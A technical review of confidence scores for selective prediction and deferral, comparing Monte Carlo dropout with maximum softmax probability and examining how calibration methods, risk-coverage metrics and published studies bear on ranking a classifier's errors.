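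Verdoja and Kyrki (2020), in *Notes on the Behavior of MC Dropout*, worked out what does determine the spread in a very simple case. For a one-layer linear network with K units and dropout rate r, trained to predict numbers with average ȳ, it is

variance = K r (1 − r) ȳ² / (K − K r + r)²

The formula for the variance between passes includes neither the number of training examples nor the noise in them. With 500 units and an average of 10, the variance is 0.050 at a dropout rate of 0.2 and 0.199 at a rate of 0.5. In experiments at a rate of 0.2, making the training values ten times as noisy raised the measured variance only from 0.058 to 0.076. A larger network trained on noisy values around a constant learned to set its weights to zero and output the constant, after which every pass gave the same output.

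These results show that the variance can't be read as an absolute amount of uncertainty. They matter less for deferral, which only needs to rank inputs, because the dropout rate and the size of the network are the same for every input. The variance's dependence on the size of the output is a bigger problem, because that size differs between inputs. Verdoja and Kyrki suggest limiting dropout to the inner layers when outputs vary widely.

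Whether disagreement rises where training data is scarce seems to depend on the network. When Gal and Ghahramani extrapolated a series of carbon dioxide measurements with two kinds of network, uncertainty grew with distance from the data in one and stayed bounded in the other. In *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025) fitted curves to data with a gap in the middle. Two standard Bayesian methods became less certain in the gap, but MC dropout was about equally certain everywhere. Combining several networks trained from different random starting points restored much of the expected pattern, but this required extra training. These experiments all involved predicting numbers rather than classes, so they weaken the theoretical case for MC dropout but don't show how it ranks a classifier's errors.

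### Gains over MSP on six language tasks

The best-controlled evidence for MC dropout comes from Gu and Hopkins (2023), in *On the Evaluation of Neural Selective Prediction Methods for Natural Language Processing*. They tested the language model BERT-base on six tasks from the GLUE benchmark, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is positive, or whether two sentences mean the same thing. For each task, they trained ten networks from different random seeds on half of the training data. They used the other half for tuning and ran the final test on separate examples.

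Gu and Hopkins made every prediction with dropout off. They then ran 30 passes with dropout on and scored each prediction by the mean or the variance of its probability across those passes. Both scores and MSP therefore ranked the same predictions, so any gain came from better ordering. Their measure, which they call refinement, is the same as AUROC for errors except in how it treats ties.

MC dropout beat MSP in most trials (95% confidence interval 62% to 85%), whether its score was the mean or the variance. About 44 wins in 60 independent trials would give a similar interval. But the ten trials on each task share the same test examples, so the interval is too narrow to capture the uncertainty about a seventh task.

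A win rate also doesn't measure how much MC dropout helps, since 44 narrow wins produce the same rate as 44 wide ones. Gu and Hopkins plot the individual scores but found it hard to choose a method by eye because the scores vary so much from one trained network to the next. They still describe MSP as a strong baseline. Other comparisons have found no gain from MC dropout.

Five of the six tasks Gu and Hopkins used have only two classes. On those tasks, temperature scaling and the logit margin cannot change MSP's ordering, so MC dropout improved the ranking where they could not. Vector scaling can reorder two-class predictions, but Gu and Hopkins did not include it.

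The experiments also compared MC dropout with several more elaborate methods. One scored each prediction by its distance from training examples of the same class and of other classes, and did worse than MC dropout. Two others changed the training loss to encourage better confidence scores. Adding MC dropout to networks trained with those losses brought a similar improvement.

### Student answers and brain scans

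Mitton and colleagues applied MC dropout to networks that predict whether a student will answer the next mathematics question correctly. Such a system could leave doubtful predictions to a teacher. They tested three kinds of network, using 100 passes per prediction, on about 149,000 answers from 1,493 students who were not in the training data. Before deferral, the networks were right about 72% of the time. Deferring the 20% of predictions with the highest variance raised accuracy on the rest by 2.3 to 3.0 percentage points.

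The deferred predictions were wrong roughly 37% to 40% of the time, compared with 25% for the others, or 1.45 to 1.6 times as often. So the model's predictions were correct for most of the cases sent to a teacher. A perfect ranking by confidence would have raised accuracy to about 90% with the same share of deferrals. Much of that gap may be unavoidable, since even a good teacher can't be sure whether a student will slip.

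Mitton and colleagues compared MC dropout with a standard statistical model of question difficulty and student ability, which had no access to the network's outputs, rather than with MSP. Deferral by variance improved AUC, a measure of how well the networks separated correct from incorrect answers, about five times as much as deferral by that baseline. They suggest a temperature-scaled softmax as a stronger baseline for future work. Because the network chooses between only two outcomes, a temperature-scaled softmax would rank predictions exactly as plain MSP does, and they could have tested it with one extra pass per case.

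The study nevertheless concludes that a signal from within the model, such as MC dropout, is necessary, because difficulty, ability and similar features could explain at most 23% of the variation in mutual information. But those features don't include the network's own probability from a single pass, which is the substitute that needs the least computation and is most likely to work. The study also used only one dataset and one random seed.

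Sharma (2026), in *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction*, used the method to sort brain MRI scans into three types of tumour and a no-tumour class. Sharma trained a vision transformer and a ResNet-50 from five seeds each, made 20 passes per scan and ranked the 1,112 test scans by predictive entropy. Deferring the most uncertain 5%, about 56 scans, raised accuracy from 96.2% to 98.0% for the transformer and from 96.4% to 98.0% for the ResNet. The deferred scans included roughly half of each model's 40 or so errors.

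That is a useful result for a hospital, but again there is no comparison with MSP. Sharma rejected single-pass confidence after trying a different method from MSP, an extra output trained to predict confidence. That output soon gave nearly the same value for every scan. The networks had label smoothing of 0.1 and a best-fitting temperature of about 0.62. Both are typical of networks whose MSP improves with a simple correction, so a corrected single-pass score could plausibly have done as well as Monte Carlo dropout. The test may also be somewhat easy, because the dataset has no patient identifiers, so slices from one patient could be in both the training and the test data.

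In both studies, then, the gains show that deferral works with an MC dropout score. Neither isolates what the repeated passes added.

### Costs and conditions

MC dropout with 30 passes takes 30 times the computation of MSP. Gal and Ghahramani note that the passes can run in parallel, which reduces the running time but not the total computation. Gu and Hopkins found slightly better results with 30 passes than with 10, and no clear difference between 30 and 50.

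Monte Carlo dropout takes much less computation if dropout acts only near the end of the network, because the earlier layers give the same result in every pass and can be computed once. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (2021), a survey of practical safety methods, describes last-layer dropout as common practice. Sharma's networks have this structure. However, the disagreement between passes then reflects uncertainty only in the final layers, not in the features they receive.

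The method also requires a network that already has dropout. *Survey of Dropout Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) points out that training such a network needs no change, unlike using a group of separately trained networks. This helps particularly under differential privacy, where each additional network trained on the same data uses up part of the privacy budget. Rabanser and colleagues therefore count MC dropout as post-processing, which uses no more of that budget. The method was not post-hoc for Brenzikofer and colleagues, whose existing spine classifier lacked dropout. They had to add dropout layers and fine-tune the classifier first.

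Even if a network has dropout layers, their rate and position may not suit confidence scoring. Gal, Hron and Kendall state in *Concrete Dropout* (2017) that well-calibrated uncertainty requires a search over dropout rates, which takes too much computation for large models. Their method instead learns the rates during training. A developer who must use an existing network unchanged can do neither.

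Random passes make the score random. On input B, the probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.37, so an average over 20 passes has a standard error of about 0.08. With a threshold of 0.7, the system might keep the case on one run and defer it on the next. Sharma found that repeating the passes changed the predicted class for about one scan in 1,112. The AURC for the ResNet was 0.0105 in one set of passes and 0.0091 in another, a difference of 13%. Fixing the random seed makes the result repeatable, but the decision on a borderline case still depends on which seed the developer chose.

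Finally, the class with the highest average probability can differ from the class that the network predicts with dropout off. Sharma adopts the averaged prediction, while Gu and Hopkins keep the original one. As with vector scaling, a developer who keeps the original prediction should score it by the average probability of the originally predicted class, and one who adopts the averaged prediction has to measure accuracy again.

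## Does better calibration lead to better deferral?

Studies disagree on whether calibrating an overconfident classifier improves the choice of which cases to defer. In *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found that most of the calibration methods they tested were useless or harmful for finding errors, contrary to what they describe as common wisdom. Rabanser and Papernot likewise hold that rescaling confidence does little for deferral. Galil and colleagues, however, reported that temperature scaling can improve it. Part of the disagreement arises because "calibration" covers methods that affect the ranking of cases very differently.

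### When the order cannot change

Let s(x) be the confidence score of case x, and let φ be a strictly increasing function, one that always turns a higher score into a higher score. A system with threshold t keeps the cases with s(x) ≥ t. Since φ is strictly increasing,

s(x) ≥ t exactly when φ(s(x)) ≥ φ(t)

so a system that uses the new score with threshold φ(t) keeps exactly the same cases. The reverse also holds, because any threshold on the new score keeps the top part of the same ranking. Both scores therefore offer the same choices of coverage with the same selective risk, and AURC and AUROC do not change either. An operator who derives the threshold from costs still needs calibrated numbers, but an operator who picks it from the risk-coverage curve gains nothing.

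The proof requires a strictly increasing function, and some calibration methods don't use one. Ideal recalibration replaces each score with the fraction of predictions at that score that are correct. Suppose a classifier makes 100 predictions at 0.99, of which 80 are correct, and 100 at 0.95, of which 95 are correct. A system that keeps the half with the higher original scores has a selective risk of 20%. Ideal recalibration ranks the second group first, which lowers the risk to 5%. Calibration improves deferral here because accuracy falls as confidence rises, which also happens among EfficientNet-V2-XL's most confident predictions.

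Isotonic regression on the top score cannot reverse the order of the two groups, since it fits a function that never decreases. It gives both groups a score of 0.875, their combined accuracy, and choosing at random among the tied cases yields a risk of 12.5%. Ties can also make deferral worse, as they did with histogram binning in the tests by Le-Coz and colleagues. Rabanser and Papernot correctly state in one passage that histogram binning destroys the order within each bin, but they contradict this in another, where they say it leaves the kept cases unchanged.

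### Which methods can reorder cases

| Method | Reorders with two classes | Reorders with more classes | Can change the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictly increasing map of the top score | no | no | no |
| Isotonic regression on the top score | ties only | ties only | no |
| Histogram binning of the top score | ties, sometimes swaps bins | ties, sometimes swaps bins | no |
| Temperature scaling | no | yes | no |
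| Vector scaling | yes | yes | yes |
| Separate isotonic function for each class | yes | yes | yes |
| Averaging over dropout passes or several networks | yes | yes | yes |

Binning can reverse the order of two bins because it assigns each bin the accuracy observed on held-out data, and in a small sample the higher-confidence bin may happen to have a higher error rate.

A method that can reorder cases may make the ordering worse. Vector scaling raised AUROC for most of the networks that Le-Coz and colleagues tested but lowered it for about a fifth. The table therefore rules out some methods for a given problem, but it doesn't show that any of the others will help.

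### Splitting the gap to a perfect ordering

Rabanser and Papernot offer a more general account of what limits deferral. They compare a classifier's accuracy on the kept cases with that of the hindsight ordering, which places every error last. If a is the overall accuracy, the hindsight ordering has an accuracy of 1 up to coverage a and of a/c at any larger coverage c. The difference is the gap, and its average over all coverages is the excess AURC. They bound it as follows:

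gap ≤ label noise + limited model + ranking error + sampling error + remainder

- Label noise is the chance that even the best possible prediction is wrong, averaged over the kept cases.
- The limited-model term is the further accuracy that the classifier loses on those cases by not making the best possible prediction.
- Ranking error compares two sets of the same size. It is the accuracy on the cases with the highest true chance of being right, minus the accuracy on the cases that the score keeps.
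- Sampling error comes from testing on n cases and shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.
- The remainder covers imperfect training and changes in the data, along with smaller effects such as tied scores.

(The printed formula for the limited-model term does not match its description. It compares the chance that the prediction is right with the chance that the label is class 1, so a certain and correct prediction of class 0 gets the largest possible penalty. The definition above follows the description.)

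An invented two-class problem illustrates the terms of the bound. The classifier is always right on half of the inputs. On the other half, the best prediction would be right 80% of the time, but the classifier chooses the opposite class and is right only 20% of the time. At 50% coverage, an uninformative score keeps equal numbers of inputs from each half, so accuracy on the kept inputs is 60%. The hindsight ordering would reach 100%, so the gap is 40 percentage points. The bound adds 10 points for label noise, 30 for the limited model and 40 for ranking error, for a total of 80.

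The bound holds, but it counts some mistakes twice. The label noise and limited-model terms always add up to the full selective risk, which already includes errors that a better ranking would have deferred. The noise term can also be reduced, although Rabanser and Papernot call it irreducible. In the example, a score that kept only the easy half would bring all three terms to zero without any change to the labels or the classifier. A developer who treats the five terms as separate contributions to the gap could conclude that the example needs a larger model, when a better score would close the whole gap.

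The first step of their proof contains a more useful result. With unlimited test data,

gap = (hindsight accuracy − accuracy of the best possible ranking) + ranking error

where the best possible ranking sorts cases by their true chance of being right. Once the predictions are fixed, no score can affect the part in brackets. A post-hoc score can reduce only the ranking error, and only by changing which cases the system keeps. This supports the main advice of Rabanser and Papernot, which is to look for methods that reorder cases.

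It does not support their view that temperature scaling has an inherently limited effect. They argue that two inputs change order only where their confidence curves cross, which happens at isolated temperatures and therefore for a "vanishingly small" share of inputs. But a pair ends up in a different order whenever its curves cross an odd number of times between T = 1 and the fitted temperature, however brief each crossing is. The pair in their three-class example changes order at a temperature of about 1.7 and stays that way at every higher temperature. The number of such pairs in a real network has to be measured, and for EfficientNet-V2-XL temperature scaling cut NAURC by more than half.

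The theory also does not determine which reordering method to use. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, which contains an earlier version of the argument, recommends vector scaling because it can reorder cases. The later paper keeps the theory but reverses that recommendation.

### Calibration and ordering on CIFAR-100

The experiment behind the advice compares four approaches on a small convolutional network (CNN), ResNet-18 and the larger WideResNet-50. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* reports the results, averaged over five random seeds. Each ensemble averages five separately trained networks.

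| Approach | CNN: gap | CNN: ECE | ResNet-18: gap | ResNet-18: ECE | WideResNet-50: gap | WideResNet-50: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.086 | 14.2% | 0.033 | 5.2% | 0.031 | 6.6% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.085 | 0.8% | 0.033 | 4.5% | 0.032 | 5.0% |
| Self-Adaptive Training | 0.081 | 11.6% | 0.028 | 3.4% | 0.028 | 4.6% |
| Ensemble of five | 0.065 | 1.9% | 0.026 | 2.6% | 0.026 | 3.0% |

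The clearest evidence comes from the small CNN, where temperature scaling removed 94% of the calibration error but only about 1% of the gap. The ensemble was slightly worse calibrated than the temperature-scaled network, but its gap was 24% smaller than MSP's. A developer choosing between the ensemble and the temperature-scaled network by ECE would have picked the worse one for deferral. Temperature scaling lowered ECE by only 13% and 24% on the larger networks, so those results are weaker evidence of how a large improvement in calibration would affect deferral.

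Part of the ensemble's advantage comes from accuracy. Averaging five networks usually makes the predictions more accurate, and the gap shrinks when there are fewer errors to rank. Rabanser and Papernot's tests of two sizes of Gemma 3, a Google language model, show how much this can matter. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the larger model raised accuracy from 59.6% to 74.5% and narrowed the gap from 0.107 to 0.082. But it was no better at ranking its errors. NAURC, which allows for the difference in accuracy, was about 0.35 for the smaller model and 0.37 for the larger one. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the gap also narrowed, from 0.114 to 0.091, while NAURC stayed at 0.35.

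Temperature scaling does not change any predictions, so this problem does not affect its result. But Rabanser and Papernot trained the networks for the MSP and temperature tests with ordinary cross-entropy and no label smoothing, so the confidence ordering probably had few errors for temperature scaling to fix.

### Training methods that calibrate but harm deferral

Zhu and colleagues found that some methods that improve calibration make the ordering of predictions worse. They trained networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with several techniques known to improve calibration, including mixup and focal loss, and ranked the predictions by MSP. Focal loss gives less weight to training examples that the network already classifies confidently. The table shows averages over three runs on CIFAR-10.

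| Network | Training | ECE | AUROC for errors | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | ordinary | 4.14% | 90.8% | 0.0099 |
| ResNet-110 | mixup | 2.97% | 86.9% | 0.0151 |
| ResNet-110 | focal loss | 1.60% | 90.7% | 0.0107 |
| DenseNet | ordinary | 2.96% | 92.9% | 0.0062 |
| DenseNet | mixup | 1.39% | 91.2% | 0.0086 |
| DenseNet | focal loss | 1.36% | 92.3% | 0.0072 |

Mixup lowered ResNet-110's calibration error by more than a quarter but raised its AURC by half. Label smoothing did the most harm, with an AUROC of 81.9% and an AURC of 0.0245 on the same network. A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet showed a similar pattern.

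Zhu and colleagues attribute the harm to the way these methods reduce overconfidence, which can lower confidence in correct predictions. Suppose a network gets 95 of 100 predictions right, with a confidence of 0.99 when right and 0.80 when wrong. Its average confidence is 0.98, three percentage points above its accuracy. Training could correct the average by lowering confidence in the wrong predictions to 0.19, which would help deferral, or by lowering confidence in the right ones to 0.958, which would bring it closer to that of the wrong ones. In their experiments, mixup and label smoothing made correct predictions underconfident, and label smoothing also made the confidence scores of right and wrong predictions overlap more.

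The explanation is incomplete, because lowering all confidences by the same increasing function would also bring the two groups closer together but leave the ranking unchanged. Deferral gets worse only if training lowers confidence in some correct predictions more than in the errors ranked near them. Xia and colleagues found this uneven effect for label smoothing. Better calibration itself doesn't seem to be the cause, since focal loss reduced ECE more than mixup did on both networks but lowered AUROC much less.

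On CIFAR-100, however, mixup slightly lowered AURC for a wide residual network (from 0.0520 to 0.0505) and for DenseNet (from 0.0674 to 0.0648). AUROC did not improve in either case, so the gain probably came from more accurate predictions.

Most of these methods act during training, so the results apply more to training a network than to adjusting a finished one. Temperature scaling, the main post-hoc method in the study, made error detection slightly worse when the temperature was fitted on held-out images. Fitting it on the test images themselves, which developers can't do in practice, brought a negligible improvement. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024), a follow-up, extends the criticism to more post-hoc methods and to methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs. It recommends training that seeks flat minima, where small changes to the weights barely affect the loss. A developer with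 a finished classifier would have to retrain it to use this remedy.

Calibration and ordering need not conflict during training. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) trains networks with a loss based on AURC and reports better calibration for individual classes than with existing calibration losses.

### Predicting the classifier's own errors

Good calibration on average can hide differences between groups of cases. Suppose a hospital takes half its scans on scanner A and half on scanner B, and its classifier gives every scan a confidence of 0.8. The classifier is right on 90% of the scans from scanner A and 70% of those from scanner B. It is perfectly calibrated overall, but deferring the scans from scanner B halves the selective risk, from 20% to 10%.

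Multicalibration is a stricter requirement that would expose this fault. It asks for calibration within every group in a large collection, such as the scans from each scanner, as well as on average. Checking every group one by one is impractical, but there is a simpler test. The developer trains a second model to predict the classifier's errors and sees whether it beats the classifier's own estimate, which is 1 minus the confidence:

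advantage = average of (error − own estimate)² − average of (error − second model's estimate)²

where "error" is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. For the two scanners, the classifier always estimates an error rate of 0.2. A second model that knows the scanner estimates 0.1 or 0.3. The average squared errors are 0.16 and 0.15, so the advantage is 0.01.

*When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) proved that, for two-class predictors and a broad range of losses, predicting a classifier's loss better than the classifier itself does is closely equivalent to finding groups on which it is miscalibrated. Any second model that predicts the loss better reveals such a group, and any sufficiently large miscalibration lets some second model predict the loss better. In the paper's experiments, second models gained more over classifiers with a larger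 multicalibration error. For some losses, however, miscalibration at certain predictions gives a second model no advantage. With squared loss, a prediction of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.25 whatever the label, so a second model cannot improve on the classifier's loss estimate there even if the true probability is 0.9.

If the second model sees only the confidence score, it can detect only ordinary miscalibration. With the image or the network's hidden features, it can also find groups like the two scanners. Gollakota and colleagues point out that a hospital may have information the classifier never received, such as a patient's medical history. A second model that uses this information may improve even on a classifier that made the best possible use of the X-ray.

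A second model can gain an advantage in this test even when the classifier ranks cases correctly, so Rabanser and Papernot, who apply the test to deferral, go too far in treating a large advantage as proof of poor ordering. If a classifier reports 0.99 for predictions that are right 90% of the time and 0.90 for predictions that are right 60% of the time, its ranking is correct, but a second model gains an advantage just by learning the two true rates. The developer should first calibrate the top score with an increasing function, which leaves the ranking unchanged. If a second model still has an advantage on new data, cases with the same score differ in their true chance of error, and a better ordering exists.

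They also claim that the ranking error is at most √(2 × advantage) at every coverage, where the advantage is the most that any second model can gain. Their proof omits a division by coverage, and the claim fails when coverage is low. Suppose every case has a confidence of 0.82, but the classifier is always right on a tenth of the cases and right 80% of the time on the rest. The largest possible advantage is 0.0036, which would limit the ranking error to 8.5 percentage points. At 10% coverage, the best ranking gives 100% accuracy and ranking by the classifier's score gives 82%, a difference of 18 points. The correct bound, √(2 × advantage / coverage), allows up to 27 points here. Even when the average advantage is small, an operator who keeps only a few cases can therefore gain a lot from a better ranking.

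Deferral is not necessarily nearly perfect just because a second model has no advantage. That model may be too weak to find the pattern, or the remaining errors may be unpredictable.

In their version of the test, Rabanser and Papernot trained a small second network on the 512 hidden features of a ResNet-18. On CIFAR-100, its advantage over MSP grew substantially during training, even with temperature scaling, but stayed near its starting level for Self-Adaptive Training and ensembles. On Stanford Cars it grew for every approach except the ensemble, and on CIFAR-10 it grew for none of them. The curves show only the change since the first round of training, so a flat curve could also mean that the advantage was large from the start. Temperature scaling also left ResNet-18 with an ECE of 4.5% on CIFAR-100, so part of the advantage there may reflect ordinary miscalibration. A more direct check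 is to rank new cases by the second network's estimate and compare the selective risk with that of MSP at the coverage the operator intends to use.

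## Does Monte Carlo dropout find errors that one pass misses?

Averaging over dropout passes can change how cases rank by confidence, even in a two-class network, where temperature scaling cannot. But most studies that compare MC dropout directly with MSP have found that it performs little or no better, and a few have found that it performs worse.

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) reports an early comparison on standard image datasets. *Investigating Selective Prediction Approaches Across Several Tasks* (Varshney, Mishra and Baral, 2022) covers language tasks, and *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) covers medical images. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) introduces FD-Shifts, a benchmark that also includes images unlike the training data.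 The most recent comparison, *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (Wundram and Baumgartner, 2025), is on glaucoma, an eye disease.

| Study | Data | Network | Passes | Measure | MC dropout against MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geifman and El-Yaniv | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet | VGG-16 | not stated | risk-coverage curve | equal on CIFAR, much worse on ImageNet |
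| Varshney and colleagues | 17 language datasets | BERT-base | 10 and 30 | area under the risk-coverage curve | slightly better on familiar text, worse on misleading text |
| Bernhardt and colleagues | 6 medical image sets | ResNet-18, ResNet-50 | 10 | AUROC for errors | no consistent difference |
| *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* | image sets with and without shifts | convolutional networks, vision transformers | 50 | AURC | no consistent gain |
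| Wundram and Baumgartner | 101,442 retinal photographs | ResNet-50 | 10 | balanced accuracy | worse |

### A tie on CIFAR and a loss on ImageNet

Geifman and El-Yaniv found almost the same risk-coverage curves for MC dropout and maximum softmax probability (MSP) on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. *SelectiveNet* (2019) reports error rates for CIFAR-10 with 100 dropout passes. With no predictions deferred, the error rate was 6.79%. At 85% coverage, it was 1.82% with MC dropout and 1.78% with MSP, a difference of about three images in the 8,500 kept.

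On ImageNet, MC dropout did far worse than MSP. When VGG-16 deferred 40% of the images, its error on the rest was 10% with MSP and more than 20% with MC dropout. With MSP, the network could defer only 18% of the images and still have a lower error rate (19.5%) than it had with MC dropout when deferring 40%.

The choice of score probably explains part of this loss. Geifman and El-Yaniv ranked predictions by the variance of the top class's probability, which cannot exceed p̄(1 − p̄) when the average is p̄. With two classes, the top class's average is at least 0.5, so the limit falls as confidence rises. With 1,000 classes, the average may be only 0.1, which gives a limit of 0.09, the same as at 0.9. An image with a low average can therefore have as little variance as one with a high average, whereas MSP ranks the first far below the second. The choice of score cannot explain all of the loss,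 because CIFAR-100 also has enough classes for such cases to occur.

Networks other than VGG-16 also have this problem. Galil and colleagues ran 30 dropout passes on ImageNet classifiers and consistently got a lower AUROC than with the ordinary softmax score.

### Small gains on familiar text

Varshney and colleagues trained BERT-base to judge whether one sentence follows from another (inference), spot duplicate questions and answer questions about a text. On new examples of the same kind as the training data, MC dropout improved the area under the risk-coverage curve by an average of 0.28 points on the inference tasks. MC dropout was also the best method they tested for spotting duplicates. On inference data from other sources, the improvement shrank to 0.08 points.

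On duplicate-detection examples designed to mislead the model, MC dropout made the area worse by about 1.75 points. Varshney and colleagues suggest that the individual passes predict poorly on such examples and that combining them makes the confidence estimate even worse. This explanation is incomplete, because MSP relies on the same poorly performing network and did better than MC dropout.

The gains on familiar text agree with the trials by Gu and Hopkins, where MC dropout usually beat MSP. The 0.28 points indicate roughly how much it helped. But MC dropout does not reliably beat MSP. It did slightly worse in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020), which tested BERT and two image networks and, like Gu and Hopkins, took every prediction from a pass with dropout off.

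### Conflicting results on medical images

To isolate the effect of the repeated passes, Bernhardt and colleagues trained every network with dropout at a rate of 0.1 and switched it on at test time only for the MC dropout scores. Some earlier comparisons had taken MSP from a network trained without dropout, so any difference could have come from the training instead of the passes.

The six datasets include microscope images of tissue, abdominal CT scans, chest X-rays, breast ultrasound and retinal photographs. Over five training runs per dataset, neither MC dropout nor any of the other advanced methods consistently beat MSP. The result was the same with two other network designs, and using more than ten passes did not notably improve performance.

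Dropout did better in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023), which extended the FD-Shifts approach to four medical tasks. The mean top probability over dropout passes was the best score overall. The table gives AURC in percent for test images that resemble the training data, averaged over three runs.

| Score | Chest X-rays | Skin lesions | Cell microscopy | Lung nodules |
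|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 15.3 | 0.544 | 13.3 | 6.69 |
| Mean top probability over passes | 14.9 | 0.544 | 12.6 | 5.80 |
| Entropy of the average output | 15.1 | 0.544 | 13.2 | 5.80 |
| Average entropy of the separate passes | 15.1 | 0.544 | 13.3 | 5.68 |

The mean top probability lowered AURC by 13% for lung nodules, 5% for cell microscopy and 3% for chest X-rays. For skin lesions, all four scores agree to three digits, including on the shifted images. Dropout seems to have had almost no effect on that network's outputs.

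The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because Bernhardt and colleagues used AUROC to keep differences in accuracy from affecting the comparison. In the second study, the averaged outputs may have ranked errors better or contained fewer errors, and AURC alone does not separate the two effects.

MC dropout seems to fail most clearly on glaucoma. Wundram and Baumgartner measured balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on diseased and healthy eyes, because only about 3% of the photographs show glaucoma. As they deferred more cases, balanced accuracy on the rest rose when they chose which cases to defer by softmax confidence, but fell steadily when they chose by MC dropout variance.

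Balanced accuracy can fall while selective risk improves. Before deferral, the MC dropout network recognised 64.6% of diseased eyes and 88.5% of healthy ones. In 10,000 photographs with 300 cases of glaucoma, it would find 194 cases, miss 106 and raise about 1,115 false alarms, for an error rate of 12.2%. If the system deferred every photograph it classified as glaucoma, the 106 missed cases would be the only errors among the remaining 8,691, and selective risk would drop to 1.2%. Balanced accuracy would also drop, from 0.77 to 0.50, because the system would misclassify every diseased eye it did not defer.

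The fall in balanced accuracy is still a warning, because a screening programme exists to find those 106 patients. But it does not prove that variance ranked the errors worse than MSP would have. The two scores also ranked predictions from different networks. The network used with MSP recognised only 53.2% of diseased eyes, so MSP had more missed cases and fewer false alarms to detect.

### When dropout changes the errors

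Using the prediction averaged over dropout passes changes the set of errors that the confidence score has to detect. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices* stresses this point, and it is one reason FD-Shifts evaluates the classifier and its score together.

In the earlier example of ten ranked predictions, the mistakes were at ranks 4, 8 and 10. If averaging over passes corrects the mistake at rank 10 without changing the ranking, only the mistakes at ranks 4 and 8 remain.

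| | Mistakes at ranks | Accuracy | AURC | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 4, 8, 10 | 70% | 0.153 | 0.76 |
| Averaged passes | 4, 8 | 80% | 0.143 | 0.56 |

The ranking is the same in both rows. The only difference is that MC dropout corrects the prediction in last place, which was the easiest mistake to find. This improves AURC but makes AUROC much worse, so two researchers could run the same experiment, choose different measures and publish opposite conclusions about whether MC dropout detects errors.

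Scoring the original predictions with both methods avoids the problem. *SelectiveNet* and Gu and Hopkins did this.

### When the methods defer different shares of cases

*MYTHTRIAGE* (Jung, Mittal and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for finding myths about opioid addiction in YouTube videos. A small language model, DeBERTa, classifies each video as supporting a myth, opposing it or doing neither, and passes low-confidence cases to the much larger GPT-4o. For the myth that treatment with medication merely replaces one drug with another, the paper compares several deferral scores on 305 videos labelled by clinical researchers. It uses macro F1, which combines precision with the share of true cases found and gives the three classes equal weight.

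| Method | Share sent to GPT-4o | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa alone | 0% | 0.77 |
| MSP | 31% | 0.81 |
| Entropy from one pass | 90% | 0.87 |
| MC dropout, 20 passes | 90% | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o alone | 100% | 0.87 |

MC dropout has a higher F1 than MSP, but it defers 90% of the videos to GPT-4o, so its F1 almost entirely reflects GPT-4o's performance. Entropy from a single pass did just as well at the same deferral rate, so these results give no evidence that the other 19 passes found errors that one pass misses.

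Deferring videos at random would also have raised F1. If F1 grew in proportion to the share deferred, random deferral would give about 0.80 at 31% and 0.86 at 90%. These estimates are rough because F1 does not grow exactly in proportion, but MSP and MC dropout each score only about 0.01 above them. With 305 videos, a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

The deferral rates differ because of how Jung and colleagues set the thresholds. For each score, they picked the threshold that gave the highest F1 on the validation videos that DeBERTa kept. This rule doesn't penalize deferral, so it can choose a threshold that sends nearly every video to GPT-4o. They reasonably rejected MC dropout as too expensive for their system. But the high deferral rate comes from the threshold, and they could have set one for any of the scores that deferred 31% of the videos. Comparing F1 at that rate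 would show which score best identifies the videos to defer.

Even a precise result at one threshold leaves most of the ordering unknown. Alshamlan (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, describes a classifier that deferred 18 of 1,000 images. Twelve of the 18 were among its 34 errors. The rule therefore caught a share t = 12/34 of the errors, at the price of deferring a share f = 6/966 of the correct predictions. These two numbers limit AUROC only to the range

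t(1 − f) ≤ AUROC ≤ 1 − f(1 − t)

which runs from 0.351 to 0.996. The lower limit is what results if the score ranks the other 22 errors above all the correct predictions that the system kept, and the upper limit if it ranks them all below. A score that looks excellent at 98% coverage could be worse than random for an operator who needs to defer half the cases.

### Unequal tuning

Unlike MSP, which has nothing to tune, MC dropout requires choosing a dropout rate, the layers to apply it to, the number of passes and a score. A poor result may therefore reflect poor settings more than a weakness of the method. The studies made these choices very differently. Bernhardt and colleagues placed dropout after every layer of weights and chose a rate of 0.1 using validation data. *SelectiveNet* used a rate of 0.5, as MC dropout's inventors recommended. Wundram and Baumgartner applied dropout at a rate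 of 0.2 in one place near the end of the network.

Unequal tuning can also favour MC dropout. If researchers try four dropout scores on the test data and report the best one, chance alone will give it an advantage over a single MSP score. Plain MSP is also a weak baseline for networks such as EfficientNet-V2-XL, whose confidence ranking improves greatly with a simple correction of the logits. If a developer tunes MC dropout on labelled data, a fair comparison requires tuning a corrected single-pass score on the same data.

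### Better predictions or extra information?

Supporters of MC dropout usually argue that disagreement between passes reveals uncertainty that one pass misses. Another explanation is that the passes act as an ensemble, which predicts better than a single pass. Varshney and colleagues favour this explanation. They found that 30 passes worked better than 10 and attributed this to a more accurate combined output.

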